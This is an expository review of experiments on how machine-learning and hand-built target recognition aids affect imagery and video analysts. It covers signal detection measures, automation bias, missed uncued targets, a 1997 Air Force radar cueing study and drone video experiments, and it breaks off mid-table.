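# Experiments with machine-learning target recognition aids for imagery and video analysts

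## How target recognition aids work and how their effect on analysts is measured

An imagery analyst searches pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones for particular objects or people, such as a missile launcher under trees, a tank, a man with a rifle or a missing hiker. A video analyst does the same with video, often while the drone is still in the air. The pictures may be ordinary photographs, infrared images that show heat, or radar images. A radar sensor builds images from the echoes of its own radio pulses, so it can make them at night and through cloud. Most pictures contain no target, and people who stare at empty terrain for hours miss targets when they do appear.

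A target recognition aid is software that marks or names likely targets in an image or video for a person who makes the final judgement. Military researchers tested such aids on radar imagery before 1997. Hospitals use similar software, called computer-aided detection, to circle possible tumours on X-rays. A fair amount of what psychologists know about how people search with software comes from radiology.

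The aid uses a detector, an algorithm that finds candidate objects and gives each one a score. Someone, usually the designer, sets a confidence threshold, and the aid displays only the candidates that score above it. It marks them on the screen with cues, which may be boxes, arrows or tints. A parked truck that scores 0.7 gets a box if the threshold is 0.6, but if the threshold is 0.8 the aid shows nothing and the analyst never learns that the detector scored the truck. The analyst accepts or rejects each cue and, at least in principle, also searches the rest of the image for targets that the aid failed to mark.

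A box is an example of hard highlighting because an object either has one or doesn't. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) proposed using graded tints instead, with strength that follows the detector's score, so doubtful candidates appear fainter.

Engineers either write down what a target should look like or train a detector on examples. A hand-built radar detector might pick out spots much brighter than the ground around them, discard those too big or too small to be a vehicle, and compare the rest with stored templates. A learned detector, now usually a deep neural network, is trained on pictures that people have labelled. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the detector's scores fit the labels. Learned detectors are generally far more accurate on photographs, but their errors are harder to explain. When a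 hand-built detector mistakes a barn for a vehicle, an engineer can often trace the error to a bright metal roof of about the right size, and an analyst who has seen a few such errors will expect more of them. When a network marks one patch of scrub and skips a similar patch beside it, the analyst may find nothing in the picture that helps predict the next error. This difference is one of degree, since complicated hand-built detectors can also confuse their users.

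### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

To test an aid, experimenters record two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of real targets that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that the observer reports as targets. The hit rate alone is not enough because an observer could find every target by reporting everything as a target.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, turns these into two further numbers. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well an observer tells targets from non-targets, apart from how willing the observer is to say "target". The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer needs before saying it. The formulas are:

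d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means the observer is guessing. The value of c is positive for observers who are cautious about reporting a target and negative for those who report targets readily.

Suppose an analyst working alone reports 80 of 100 targets and 10 of 100 harmless objects. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d' of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. With an aid, the same analyst reports 90 of the targets and 20 of the harmless objects. The d' is still 2.12, but c has moved to −0.22. The analyst finds ten more targets but is no better at telling targets from harmless objects. Researchers who looked only at the hit rate would have concluded that the aid was a success.

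The same arithmetic applies to a detector. Kneusel and Mozer rate their simulated classifiers by d'. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error are equally common, a d' of 0.75 corresponds to an error rate of 36%, 1.69 to 20% and 3.07 to 6%. Moving the threshold trades missed targets for false cues, which are marks on things that aren't targets, but doesn't change d'. Non-targets in open terrain have no natural count, so many experimenters report false alarms per image or per square kilometre. d' can't be calculated from those results.

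### Missed targets that the aid did not mark

Experimenters have repeatedly reported that aids increase two kinds of error. People find fewer uncued targets (real targets that the aid failed to mark) than they would have found in the same images without an aid. They also report a non-target more often when the aid has marked it. Much of the evidence comes from mock aids, whose right and wrong outputs the experimenters write themselves.

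In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) used a letter search to study the problem of uncued targets. Their 163 participants, nearly all of them online, looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls. Each display had twelve letters on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram, and a third of the displays contained a T. One group searched without cues. A second group saw a red circle on every display with a T, around the T on 75% of them and around an L on the other 25%. The circle also appeared around an L on half of the displays without a T. For the third group, the experimenters reversed the percentages, so that the circle was around the T on only 25% of the displays that had one. All groups saw the same displays, and the experimenters chose at random which displays had a misplaced circle.

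With the mostly accurate circle, people found 78% of the Ts, compared with 63% without circles, and d' rose from 2.12 to 2.87. With this circle, they found 89% of the Ts that were circled but only 42% of the Ts on displays where the circle was on an L, a third fewer than without circles. With the mostly misplaced circle, they found 62%, about the same as without circles.

Response times suggest why. On displays with no T, people without an aid took about 4.4 seconds to give up. People with the mostly accurate circle gave up after 3.5 seconds when no circle was present and 3.3 seconds when one was, so they generally searched for less time, and the circle itself shortened the search only a little further.

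Some of this behavior was sensible. With the mostly accurate circle, someone who had checked the circled letter and found an L had only a one in five chance that a T was somewhere else on the display, compared with three in seven with the mostly misplaced circle. (Both figures follow from the proportions in the design.) People stopped looking where further search was least likely to find a T, but they still missed the targets that were there. In the cued groups, a display with no circle never held a T, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an aid that marks nothing in an image that does contain a target.

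Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, found something similar in a setting closer to a battlefield. They simulated augmented reality, in which a display lays computer graphics over the wearer's view. Sixteen people, eight of them military, sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain and looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow always cued the tanks but never the soldiers. On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device with no arrow of its own stood within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. Participants had been told that reporting it took priority. They found the device on 72% of the trials in which it stood near an uncued soldier and 53% of those in which it stood near a cued tank.

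The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arrow, because tanks and soldiers also differ in appearance. Each trial also ended with the first report, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank could not go on to report the device. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, later found that people noticed unexpected targets beside a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. That agrees with the letter experiment, where the unreliable circle did no harm.

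The plainest explanation for why a mark on one object can make people miss another is that the mark draws attention to itself. Kneusel and Mozer recount a 1993 experiment in which Krupinski and colleagues drew circles on chest X-rays. The circles contained a tumour only half the time, so they gave no information about whether one was there, yet radiology residents became worse at detecting tumours outside them. In later work by Drew and colleagues, eye tracking confirmed that highlights narrowed the area people searched. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) reached the conclusion in their title, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, from two eye-tracking experiments with 20 participants. The response times above instead support a separate mechanism, early stopping. People may also treat the lack of a mark as evidence. If an aid marks nine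 targets in ten, an unmarked hillside is less likely to hold one, and a tired analyst may count it as cleared.

Unreliable aids do not always make people miss more targets. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers click on tanks in computer-drawn grassland, with tank icons floating above some of the objects. For one group, the mock aid's only errors were leaving tanks unmarked. At its lowest reliability, it left 27 of 36 tanks unmarked, but people missed no more tanks than they had with no icons. They searched longer as the icons became scarcer.

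The test conditions were favourable. The tanks stood in the open, there was no time limit, and everyone had practised with a very bad aid beforehand. The unaided scenes always came first, so participants had more practice by the time they reached the aided ones. The comparison also combined the results for all the tanks, so when the aid left only six of the 36 unmarked, better detection of the other 30 could have hidden worse detection of those six.

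### False cues that people accept

An analyst has good reason to treat a cue as evidence, but should still look at the object it marks. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow an aid's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself.

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) showed each of 56 students a picture of a small toy block construction for five seconds. The students, wearing augmented reality headsets, then looked for it in a room that held 48 such constructions. In one condition, a green arrow in the headset pointed to the object. For half of the students, the arrow was wrong on 17% of the trials. On those trials it pointed to a lookalike, the true object wasn't in the room, and the right answer was "not present". The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might be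 imperfect. They answered correctly on 89% of the trials where the arrow was right and 13% of those where it was wrong.

Students without any cue were right about 65% of the time. A person who errs after a wrong arrow may have followed it blindly, or may have checked and mistaken the lookalike for the real object. Warden and colleagues used the unaided error rate as a rough estimate of honest mistakes and attributed most of the remaining errors to automation bias. That is reasonable but imprecise, because the real object was in the room in most of the unaided trials. The 13% also rests on only two wrong-arrow trials per student, or 56 in all. But the 76-point drop is too large for either weakness to explain.

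The drop was much smaller when the cue was a picture of the sought object that stayed in view. Students with the picture could compare the two objects side by side, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory. In the letter experiment, where anyone could tell a T from an L by looking long enough, false circles produced no reliable rise in false alarms. People with the mostly accurate circle reported a T on 4% of the displays that had a circle but no T, and on 6% of those that had neither. False cues therefore seem to harm performance when they are hard to check.

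The tank experiment had a similar result. For a second group, Monfort and colleagues put tank icons over houses, and people clicked on more non-tanks, especially at long range. They also missed more of the real tanks, even though every real tank had an icon. As the number of false icons grew, participants spent less time on each scene, and the researchers suspect that they gave up. Over the whole experiment, people in this group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those in the group whose aid only left tanks unmarked. However, the false icons replaced tanks, so at the lowest reliability this group had nine tanks to find and the other group had 36.

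### The claim that an aid below 70% reliability does harm

Human factors research has put the break-even point for an aid at about 70% accuracy, below which the aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from meta-analysis, which pools results from many separate experiments. In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) objected that those experiments differed greatly from one another, and tested the figure on the search for vehicles. The break-even point varied with the type of error, the distance of the targets, and whether people had to find a vehicle or name its type. It also differed between measures of performance.

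In the tank experiment, the reliability an aid needed to avoid doing harm depended on the kind of errors it made. An aid whose only errors were unmarked tanks did no harm at 25% reliability. When the only errors were false cues, people missed more tanks than they did alone once the aid's reliability fell even slightly below 100%.

An aid's reliability also depends on how it is measured. In the letter experiment, the mostly accurate circle surrounded the T on 75% of the displays that held one. But it also appeared on half of the displays that held none, so its output was right on only 58% of all displays, and any given circle had a 37.5% chance of marking a T. The aid falls well short of 70% by the last two measures, yet it still raised d'. In real searches, where targets are rare, overall accuracy is even more misleading. If one image in a hundred holds a target, an aid that never marks anything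 is right 99% of the time.

Kneusel and Mozer tested graded cues by having 25 people click on ten 2s among a hundred handwritten digits, with each digit darker or paler according to its score from a simulated classifier. When the classifier had a d' of 0.75, which means it would be wrong on about a third of the digits at an unbiased threshold, people reached their eighth target in 10.7 seconds, against 11.4 with no highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer say they tried several measures before they found a difference, so this is weak evidence of a benefit, though there was no sign of harm.

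The 70% figure is best read as a rough average over dissimilar tasks. It is too imprecise to justify rejecting an aid, and it can't establish that an aid is harmless either, because people in the letter experiment did better overall but missed a third of the uncued targets they would otherwise have found.

### Opaque errors and error overlap

Opacity and error overlap are two properties of learned detectors' errors that are often confused. An error is opaque when the user cannot see its cause or predict when it will occur. Error overlap is the degree to which the aid and the analyst fail on the same items. Opacity makes it hard for the analyst to know when to distrust the aid, while overlap limits how many of the aid's errors the analyst could catch by carefully looking again.

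An aid's errors can be predictable or opaque, and they can overlap to different degrees with the analyst's own errors. An aid that never marks vehicles under camouflage nets makes a predictable error with high overlap, because the analyst knows where to look but sees very little there. A network that misses a lone truck on open sand, for no reason anyone can find, makes an opaque error with low overlap, because nobody could have foreseen it but almost anyone who looked there would see the truck. An error can also be opaque with high overlap, as when a network misses some blurred vehicles and marks others without any visible pattern, or predictable with low overlap, as when an aid built only for vehicles misses a boat that everyone can see.

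The number of targets an analyst and an aid can find together depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 74 of 100 targets and the aid marks 90. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 2.6 targets on average, so together they could find about 97. The maximum is 90 if all ten of the aid's misses are among the analyst's 26, and 100 if none are. These figures assume that the analyst accepts every correct cue and searches the rest of the image as carefully as before, and the experiments above give good reason to doubt the second assumption. Even when overlap is low, an analyst who stops searching early can miss targets that the aid missed but that the analyst would have found alone.

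Moher and colleagues raise the less hopeful possibility that, in real use, cues will be wrong mostly on the images that people also find difficult. They prevented this in their experiment by assigning the cue errors at random.

### When the uncued targets are simply harder

Overlap also makes the most natural measure of harm, a comparison of the analyst's detection rates on cued and uncued targets, unreliable. Suppose a test has 100 targets and the aid cues 90 of them. The analyst finds 95% of the cued targets (85.5) and 37% of the ten uncued ones (3.7), for a total of 89.2. Many readers would conclude from the gap between the two rates that the aid has made the analyst careless.

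Perhaps it has. If the analyst would have found 74% of those ten targets without the aid, the aid has halved the rate. But perhaps the ten were small or half hidden, which is why the detector missed them, and the analyst would have found 37% of them anyway. Then the aid has done no harm at all. Knowing how many of the 100 targets the analyst finds unaided doesn't help, because both stories fit the same total:

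| | Aid halved the rate on the ten | The ten were hard anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: found among the 90 that the aid cues | 66.6 (74%) | 70.3 (78%) |
| Unaided: found among the ten that it does not | 7.4 (74%) | 3.7 (37%) |
| Unaided: total | 74 | 74 |
| Aided: found among the 90 cued | 85.5 (95%) | 85.5 (95%) |
| Aided: found among the ten uncued | 3.7 (37%) | 3.7 (37%) |
| Aided: total | 89.2 | 89.2 |

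The two columns differ only in unaided performance on the same ten targets, so an experimenter has to measure that performance to learn which column is correct. With a real detector, this means having comparable people search the same images without the aid and counting how many of the ten targets they find. The experiment needs many people because there are so few targets, and even then the result holds only for targets like those ten.

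A mock aid makes the effect on analysts easier to measure. If experimenters choose at random which targets to leave uncued, as in the letter experiment, those targets are on average no harder than the others. If aided participants then find fewer of them than the unaided group does, the difference can be attributed to the aid. The drawback is that random errors fall evenly on easy and hard targets, while a real detector's errors may not. Some researchers have since combined the two approaches by planting errors of their own choosing in a real detector's output.

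## Finding missile launchers in radar images with an automatic cuer, 1997

American aircrews hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers throughout the 1991 Gulf War, but there was no evidence afterwards that they had destroyed any. A launcher's crew could drive away within three to five minutes of firing. The US Air Force wanted software that would find launchers in radar images, preferably with no person involved. But the algorithms of the time performed poorly on natural terrain, and lowering their thresholds to catch more targets produced too many false alarms, so the near-term plan was for the software to help an operator. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a test of such an aid at the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory in Ohio.

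The images came from synthetic aperture radar. A radar needs a long antenna to capture fine detail, and a fighter aircraft has no room for one. Synthetic aperture radar instead records echoes from many points along the aircraft's path and combines them in a computer to produce the detail that a much longer antenna would give. Metal surfaces and corners send back strong echoes and look bright, while smooth ground reflects most of the pulse away and looks dark. An F-15 with an improved radar had collected the images over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 1995, at a resolution of about four feet. A Scud launcher is 43.5 feet long, so it was about eleven pixels long in the images.

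Every image showed three vehicles near each other: a working Soviet launcher, a German truck that the Air Force had included because it was easy to confuse with the launcher, and a smaller communications van. The aircraft imaged them at three sites: a level field of grass and sand, a road beside a line of trees, and an area of bushes and young pines. The last site, which the researchers called "sparse", was the most cluttered because its scattered trees produced their own echoes and shadows.

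### How the aid placed its boxes

The aid was a hand-built detector designed with three stages. The first calculated how strongly the radar return at each point stood out from its surroundings. The second grouped neighbouring points that passed a threshold into regions. The third, a classifier, was meant to judge which regions looked like a launcher, but there weren't enough images to train it. The experiment went ahead without it, so the aid could detect bright objects but couldn't distinguish launchers from other objects, such as pine trees.

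The first two stages found from zero to 51 regions in an image. See and colleagues kept the four that stood out most and drew a white box on each. They stopped at four because they read earlier experiments as showing that operators wouldn't tolerate more than four false cues.

In a third of the aided images, the four boxes marked all three vehicles and one piece of clutter. In another third, they marked the launcher, the truck and two pieces of clutter, and in the rest, all four marked clutter. Overall, only one box in six marked a launcher. The researchers selected images to make the three groups equal, so the aid's 67% hit rate for launchers reflects their selection and is weak evidence of how often it would find one in use.

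### What the observers did

Twelve volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base took part. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had been in earlier experiments with similar images. Each completed 360 trials, viewing the same 180 images once with boxes and once without, in separate blocks. Half of the observers started with the boxes. All of them knew that every image contained a launcher, and they had to click on it and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They could click outside the boxes or switch them off.

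Since a launcher was always present, the experiment doesn't measure how often people report a launcher in empty terrain. Observers also couldn't give up and answer "nothing here", which is how people missed uncued targets in the letter search by Moher and colleagues. See and colleagues calculated d' from the percentage of correct choices, using published tables for choices among a fixed number of alternatives. They assumed three alternatives, one for each vehicle, but an observer could also click on a tree, so the plain percentages are easier to trust than d'.

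Observers found the launcher on 79% of trials both with and without boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. But their mean confidence rose from 4.1 without boxes to 4.4 with them, a statistically significant difference. It rose most among the scattered pines, from 3.1 to 3.8, although accuracy there was 63% without boxes and 62% with them.

See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit because they prefer an operator who believes in their work to one who performs equally well but doesn't. This is hard to accept, since a pilot who is wrong on 38% of images should be unsure, and one who feels surer without being more accurate is more likely to attack the wrong vehicle.

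### Accuracy when the boxes were right and wrong

The researchers then split the aided trials by what the boxes had marked, an analysis they hadn't originally planned. These are the percentages of correct clicks:

| | Open field | Treeline | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Boxes on no vehicle | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
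| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

When all four boxes were false cues, accuracy was 71%, significantly below the unaided 79%. Observers were also slower. Among the pines, they took 14.5 seconds on average to answer correctly, compared with 8.6 without boxes. With boxes on all three vehicles, accuracy rose to 88%. The d' scores moved in the same direction as accuracy, but the drop with four false cues, from 1.8 to 1.6, was not statistically significant. See and colleagues concluded that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid.

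Even taken at face value, this effect is much smaller than the one Warden and colleagues found with arrows in a headset, where only 13% of answers were correct after a wrong arrow. Here, in most of the trials where all four boxes were wrong, people rejected them and clicked on the unmarked launcher. One likely reason is that people can take a single arrow as the answer, whereas at least three of four boxes must be false when there is only one launcher. The observers had also practised with examples of every kind of cueing, including images where the boxes marked no vehicle.

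### Whether the failed images were simply harder

The 71% covers the 60 trials in which the aid's four boxes missed every vehicle, while the 79% covers all 180 images, so the gap may partly reflect that uncued targets can be harder to see.

See and colleagues could have checked whether the images on which the aid failed were harder to begin with. The same twelve people had searched the same images without boxes, so the researchers only needed to pick out the unaided trials for those images. They don't report this comparison. In both their results and their discussion, they compare each group of aided images with the unaided average for all the images, and they never mention this possibility.

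There is good reason to suspect that the launchers the aid missed were also harder for people to find. The aid ranked regions by how strongly they stood out, and the observers were told to look for three bright returns close together, so both relied on much the same evidence. The aircraft had imaged the vehicles from angles between tail-on and head-on, and a vehicle's echo changes with the angle. A launcher with a faint echo could easily fall outside the aid's top four regions and also go unnoticed by a person. Each group had equal numbers of images from the three sites, so the type of terrain can't explain the gap, but images from the same site could still differ in difficulty.

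The open-field results suggest that the groups did differ. Accuracy was 100% when every box was false, 95% with boxes on the launcher and truck, and 86% with boxes on all three vehicles. A box on each vehicle might lead someone to choose the wrong one, but it's hard to see how four boxes on clutter could help anyone find a launcher. More likely, some sets of images were easier to begin with. If so, the open-field images on which the aid failed were the easy ones, which biased the results there in the aid's favour.

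The averages are also consistent with the boxes having no effect on accuracy and the three groups differing only in difficulty. In that case, the three aided figures at each site should average out to the unaided figure, since the images are the same. The aided average was 94% against 95% unaided in the open field, 83% against 80% at the treeline, and 62% against 63% among the pines. It is possible that false boxes did harm and correct boxes helped, but the gains and losses must then have nearly cancelled out at all three sites. A difference in difficulty alone explains the results at least as well.

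Another weakness is the small number of distinct images. The researchers started with 87 and mirrored eleven of them, so the 180 trials must have repeated some images. All twelve observers scored 100% on the open-field trials where the boxes missed every vehicle, which could easily happen if those trials repeated a few easy images. Each figure in the table may therefore depend heavily on the quirks of a few images.

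If the harm was real, its cause is unclear, because every launcher the aid missed appeared with four false cues. See and colleagues also don't report where the wrong clicks landed, so their results don't distinguish observers who accepted a false box from those who ignored the boxes and picked the wrong bright spot.

Data on where the wrong clicks landed would be especially useful for the pine images with boxes on both the launcher and the truck. Observers were right on 53% of these, about what they would get by choosing at random between the two boxed vehicles, yet their mean confidence was 4.3, compared with 3.1 for the site as a whole without boxes. They may have relied on the boxes to find the vehicles and then guessed which was the launcher, but this is speculation without the unaided results for those images.

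### How many false cues an aid can show

See and colleagues were surprised that the aid brought no overall improvement, because most earlier experiments had found one. They explain this with a rule they drew from those experiments, that an aid works best if it marks at least 70% of targets and shows no more than four false cues per image. Their aid had marked only 67%. But the earlier results, as they describe them, don't support either threshold very well.

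The limit of four comes from Fulkerson (1980), who had people look for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions in radar images. The aid always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false cues. People were significantly faster and more accurate than without an aid only when there was one false cue. Because the results with one and four false cues didn't differ significantly, Fulkerson concluded that up to four was acceptable. This doesn't follow, because the results with four false cues weren't significantly better than the unaided results either, and an experiment can easily be too small to distinguish an intermediate condition from the ones on either side of it. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said they were most comfortable with a moderate number of false cues, because more than four distracted them and having very few made them uneasy.

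Jauer and colleagues (1986) recommended a stricter limit of one false cue per image, based on a simulation of a radar operator's job. The probability of choosing the correct target was 0.67 both without cues and with an aid that produced three false cues per image. It rose to 0.90 with one false cue and 0.93 with no false cues. The aid in the 1997 experiment always produced at least three false cues per image, so on these results there was little reason to expect it to help much, whatever its hit rate.

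In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics* (Becker, Hayes and Gorman, 1991), participants rated the tactical value of a simulated aid that placed symbols over possible targets in infrared images. After each rating, they saw where the real targets were. The experiment combined four hit rates, from 30% to 90%, with four levels of false cues. No version scored much above 60 out of 100, and only two scored above 50. Those two marked 70% or 90% of targets and showed at most one false cue per image. In a second experiment, reducing false cues further did not raise the ratings.

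See and colleagues cite all three studies for the limit of four, but only Fulkerson's supports it, and only weakly. The other two suggest a limit of about one. Becker and colleagues also measured opinion, and people's opinions of an aid don't always reflect whether it helps them, as the rise in confidence in the 1997 experiment suggests. A count per image is a crude measure anyway, because one image may cover far more ground than another.

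The 70% hit-rate cut-off is no more certain. Becker and colleagues tested only aids that marked 50% or 70% of targets, so the cut-off could lie anywhere in that range, and an aid that marks 67% might be on either side of it. This hit rate also differs from the 70% break-even figure, which refers to overall accuracy.

In other experiments, quite inaccurate aids helped, but the conditions were easier. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) asked people to identify which of seven classes a ship in an infrared image belonged to. An aid suggested an answer that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and people did better with it at every level. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with time limits of two to eight seconds, and found that only the 70% and 90% aids gave a reliable advantage. The time limit made no difference to accuracy, and even the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds. Adams (1991)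 used aids that were right 60% or 90% of the time, and found the largest gain when people used the better aid on the most distorted images.

Participants in these ship experiments already had the object in view and didn't have to search for it, so a wrong suggestion couldn't draw their attention away from a target elsewhere. A suggestion that is right half the time is also informative when there are seven possible answers, because guessing would be right only one time in seven. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a 50% hit rate is good enough for search.

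Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) used a task closer to search, with scenes of seven to ten silhouettes, about half of them targets. The aid drew squares around 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People found more targets with either version than without the aid, and did better with the more accurate one. The 40% rate would have produced only one or two false cues per scene, well within any of the proposed limits. The aid could also suggest identities for each object. A ranked list of the three closest matches gave the best results when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate, presumably because people had more wrong information to work through. In a 1997 follow-up, Entin and Entin found that people were again more accurate with an aid but took about 25% longer to decide.

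These experiments are reasonable evidence that false cues matter and that one false cue per image is safer than three or more. They provide much less evidence about missed targets, because Fulkerson's aid never missed one and the aids in the silhouette experiments always marked 90% of the targets.

### People and recognizers on the same infrared video

The Air Force was also testing whether recognition software could detect targets that people couldn't. In 1993 it installed a recognition aid in LANTIRN, the infrared targeting pod on an F-16 fighter. The pod shows the pilot a magnified view of the ground less than two degrees wide, which aircrews compared to looking through a soda straw. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes the demonstration and the laboratory work that followed.

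The comparison consisted of 29 flights, each with two passes over the targets using the aid and two without it. On the aided passes, the pilots had orders to follow the aid's recommendations explicitly, so the demonstration couldn't test whether a pilot would notice the aid's mistakes. The Department of Defense classified the detailed results. Turner mentions only the impression that people became much worse at long range, where the aid seemed to excel, and warns that the flights were too few and too loosely controlled to establish more than trends.

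Afterwards, the Air Force's Wright Laboratory ran three contractors' recognizers on video recorded during the flights. Turner tested twelve people, ten of whom had experience with infrared images, on the same video so that later researchers could compare them with the software. The comparison required a common measure that didn't depend on counting non-targets. The laboratory ranked each recognizer's candidates by score and worked down the list, recording the share of targets found at a given number of false alarms.

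Turner adapted this for people by having them touch suspected targets on a screen, starting with the ones they were surest of. They had about five seconds for each kilometre of the aircraft's approach. He then read off the share of targets they had found at a false alarm count of two:

| Distance to targets | Eglin, Florida | Edwards, California |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 km | 95% | 82% |
| 4–5 km | 83% | 85% |
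| 6–7 km | 61% | 68% |
| 8–9 km | 45% | 54% |

Performance fell faster with distance at Eglin, probably because humid air absorbs infrared energy. At close range, people did better at Eglin than at Edwards, where the air was dry but the ground had more warm objects that could be mistaken for vehicles.

Part of the fall may have come from lack of time. The camera covered more ground from far away, so at Edwards there were almost seven targets per clip at the longest distance and between three and four at the shortest, but people had the same five seconds to touch them all. Turner also had people judge whether a marked square contained a target, which didn't require searching the whole screen. A version of d' calculated from those answers still fell, from 3.45 to 1.36 at Eglin and from 2.79 to 1.90 at Edwards, so distant targets were harder to see.

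The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight combinations of site and distance. Turner also reports 0.99 after leaving out one combination that didn't fit, although he had checked it and found no error. The 0.89 figure is fairer, and it is high enough to suggest that the share of targets found at a fixed number of false alarms can stand in for sensitivity in this kind of video.

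Turner left the comparison with the three recognizers to follow-on research, and his report gives none of their scores. If the recognizers still performed well at eight kilometres, where people found about half of the targets, they could in principle have added a great deal. But comparing overall scores would only have shown whether people or the recognizers found more targets. Measuring how much their errors overlapped would have required comparing their results target by target.

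## Air Force experiments with drone video and sensor images

An analyst can usually look at a still image for as long as the task requires, but in video from a moving drone, a target crosses the picture and disappears, and an analyst looking elsewhere may miss it. Moving objects are also hard to select, because catching them with a mouse is tiring and error-prone, according to Hild's German dissertation on eye tracking for video analysts, *Nutzung von Blickbewegungen für die Mensch-Computer-Interaktion mit dynamischen Bildinhalten* (2022).

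Carretta, Patzek and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio measured how long targets stayed in view in video from a small drone flying at about 175 feet (*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, 2009). Targets stayed in view for 2.6 seconds on average, with a range from 0.2 seconds to nearly ten. People were more likely to find targets that stayed in view longer, with a correlation of 0.53, but a target's size on the screen made no measurable difference. The link with time in view fits a model by Wilson, Devitt and Maurer (2005), in which the chance of finding a target is close to zero with less than 0.8 seconds to search, rises steeply up to about three seconds, and then rises slowly.

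An aid has to work within the few seconds that a target is visible. Suppose a detector waits for one second of consistent evidence before it displays a box, to avoid marking every passing shadow. A target visible for 2.6 seconds then has a box for the last 1.6 seconds, but a target visible for 0.9 seconds disappears before it gets one. The designer could display boxes sooner and accept more false ones, or let the analyst replay the video. The Air Force laboratory built a prototype with playback, but Plantz, Warfield and colleagues (2008) report in *Multi-Aircraft Video* that playback raised concerns about drawing attention away from the live feeds.

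The Air Force wanted one operator to watch several drones, which already leaves little attention for each feed. An operator looking at one feed may not notice a cue on another, and may miss targets on the remaining feeds while checking a cue.

Movement can also make objects easier to recognise, since the camera shows them from changing angles and in their surroundings. Carretta and colleagues had 24 people rate stills and 15-second clips on a ten-level scale of how much detail an image reveals. The clips averaged 4.5 and the stills 3.9, but people always saw the still first, so they had already studied a picture from the same pair before rating the clip.

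### Watching several feeds without an aid

Carretta and colleagues describe four experiments, all with employees of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The first measured how well 24 people did without an aid. Each person watched one-minute clips of real drone video, one, two and four at a time, and clicked on any clip in which they saw a target. They also had to count man-made objects. The participants didn't know that half of the 24 trials contained no target.

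Participants found about 75% of the targets however many feeds they watched. Their average number of false alarms rose from 1.37 with one feed to 2.16 with two and 4.83 with four, which Carretta and colleagues treat as a drawback of watching more feeds. However, four feeds contain four times as much footage, so there are about four times as many chances to mistake something for a target. The averages per feed were 1.37, 1.08 and 1.21, so participants didn't become more prone to false alarms as feeds were added.

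A detector has the same problem, because at a fixed threshold it will produce about four times as many false cues on four feeds as on one. Researchers drew limits of one or four false cues per image from earlier radar studies, but these are hard to apply to video, which has no natural equivalent of an image. A limit for video would have to be expressed as false cues per minute across all the feeds one person watches.

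The third experiment, which Plantz and colleagues describe in more detail, tested whether smaller video windows would make it easier to watch several feeds. Sixteen people watched five-minute videos, one or four at a time, in windows about 6.75 or 3.3 inches wide. They found 78% of the targets with one feed and 68% with four, but the two conditions used different videos, which may fully explain the gap. Window size made no difference to how many targets people found. With four feeds, they made an average of 3.25 false alarms in the small windows and 1.87 in the large ones. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of about ten comparisons between the two sizes, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

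Carretta and colleagues suggest that if small windows are unavoidable, the operator or a second person should confirm each suspected target from a snapshot or short clip. They acknowledge that this could delay reports and cause more missed targets, because whoever is confirming one target isn't watching for the next.

### A cueing aid on simulated drone video

Only the second of the four experiments tested a target recognition aid. Eighteen people watched simulated video from drones following city roads. Each video lasted five minutes and showed 250 parked vehicles, including ten targets, which were sport-utility vehicles with the tailgate open. Someone watching four feeds saw more than three vehicles a second.

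Six people worked without an aid, six with a weaker mock aid and six with a stronger one. Both aids put magenta corners around eleven vehicles per video. The stronger aid marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles, while the weaker aid marked six targets and five other vehicles. All participants watched one, two and four feeds. After each trial they rated their workload on a NASA questionnaire that combines ratings of mental demand, time pressure, frustration and similar factors into a score out of 100.

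| | One feed | Two feeds | Four feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, no aid | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.5% |
| Targets found, weaker aid | 97.5% | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Targets found, stronger aid | 97.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% |
| Workload, no aid | 7.6 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
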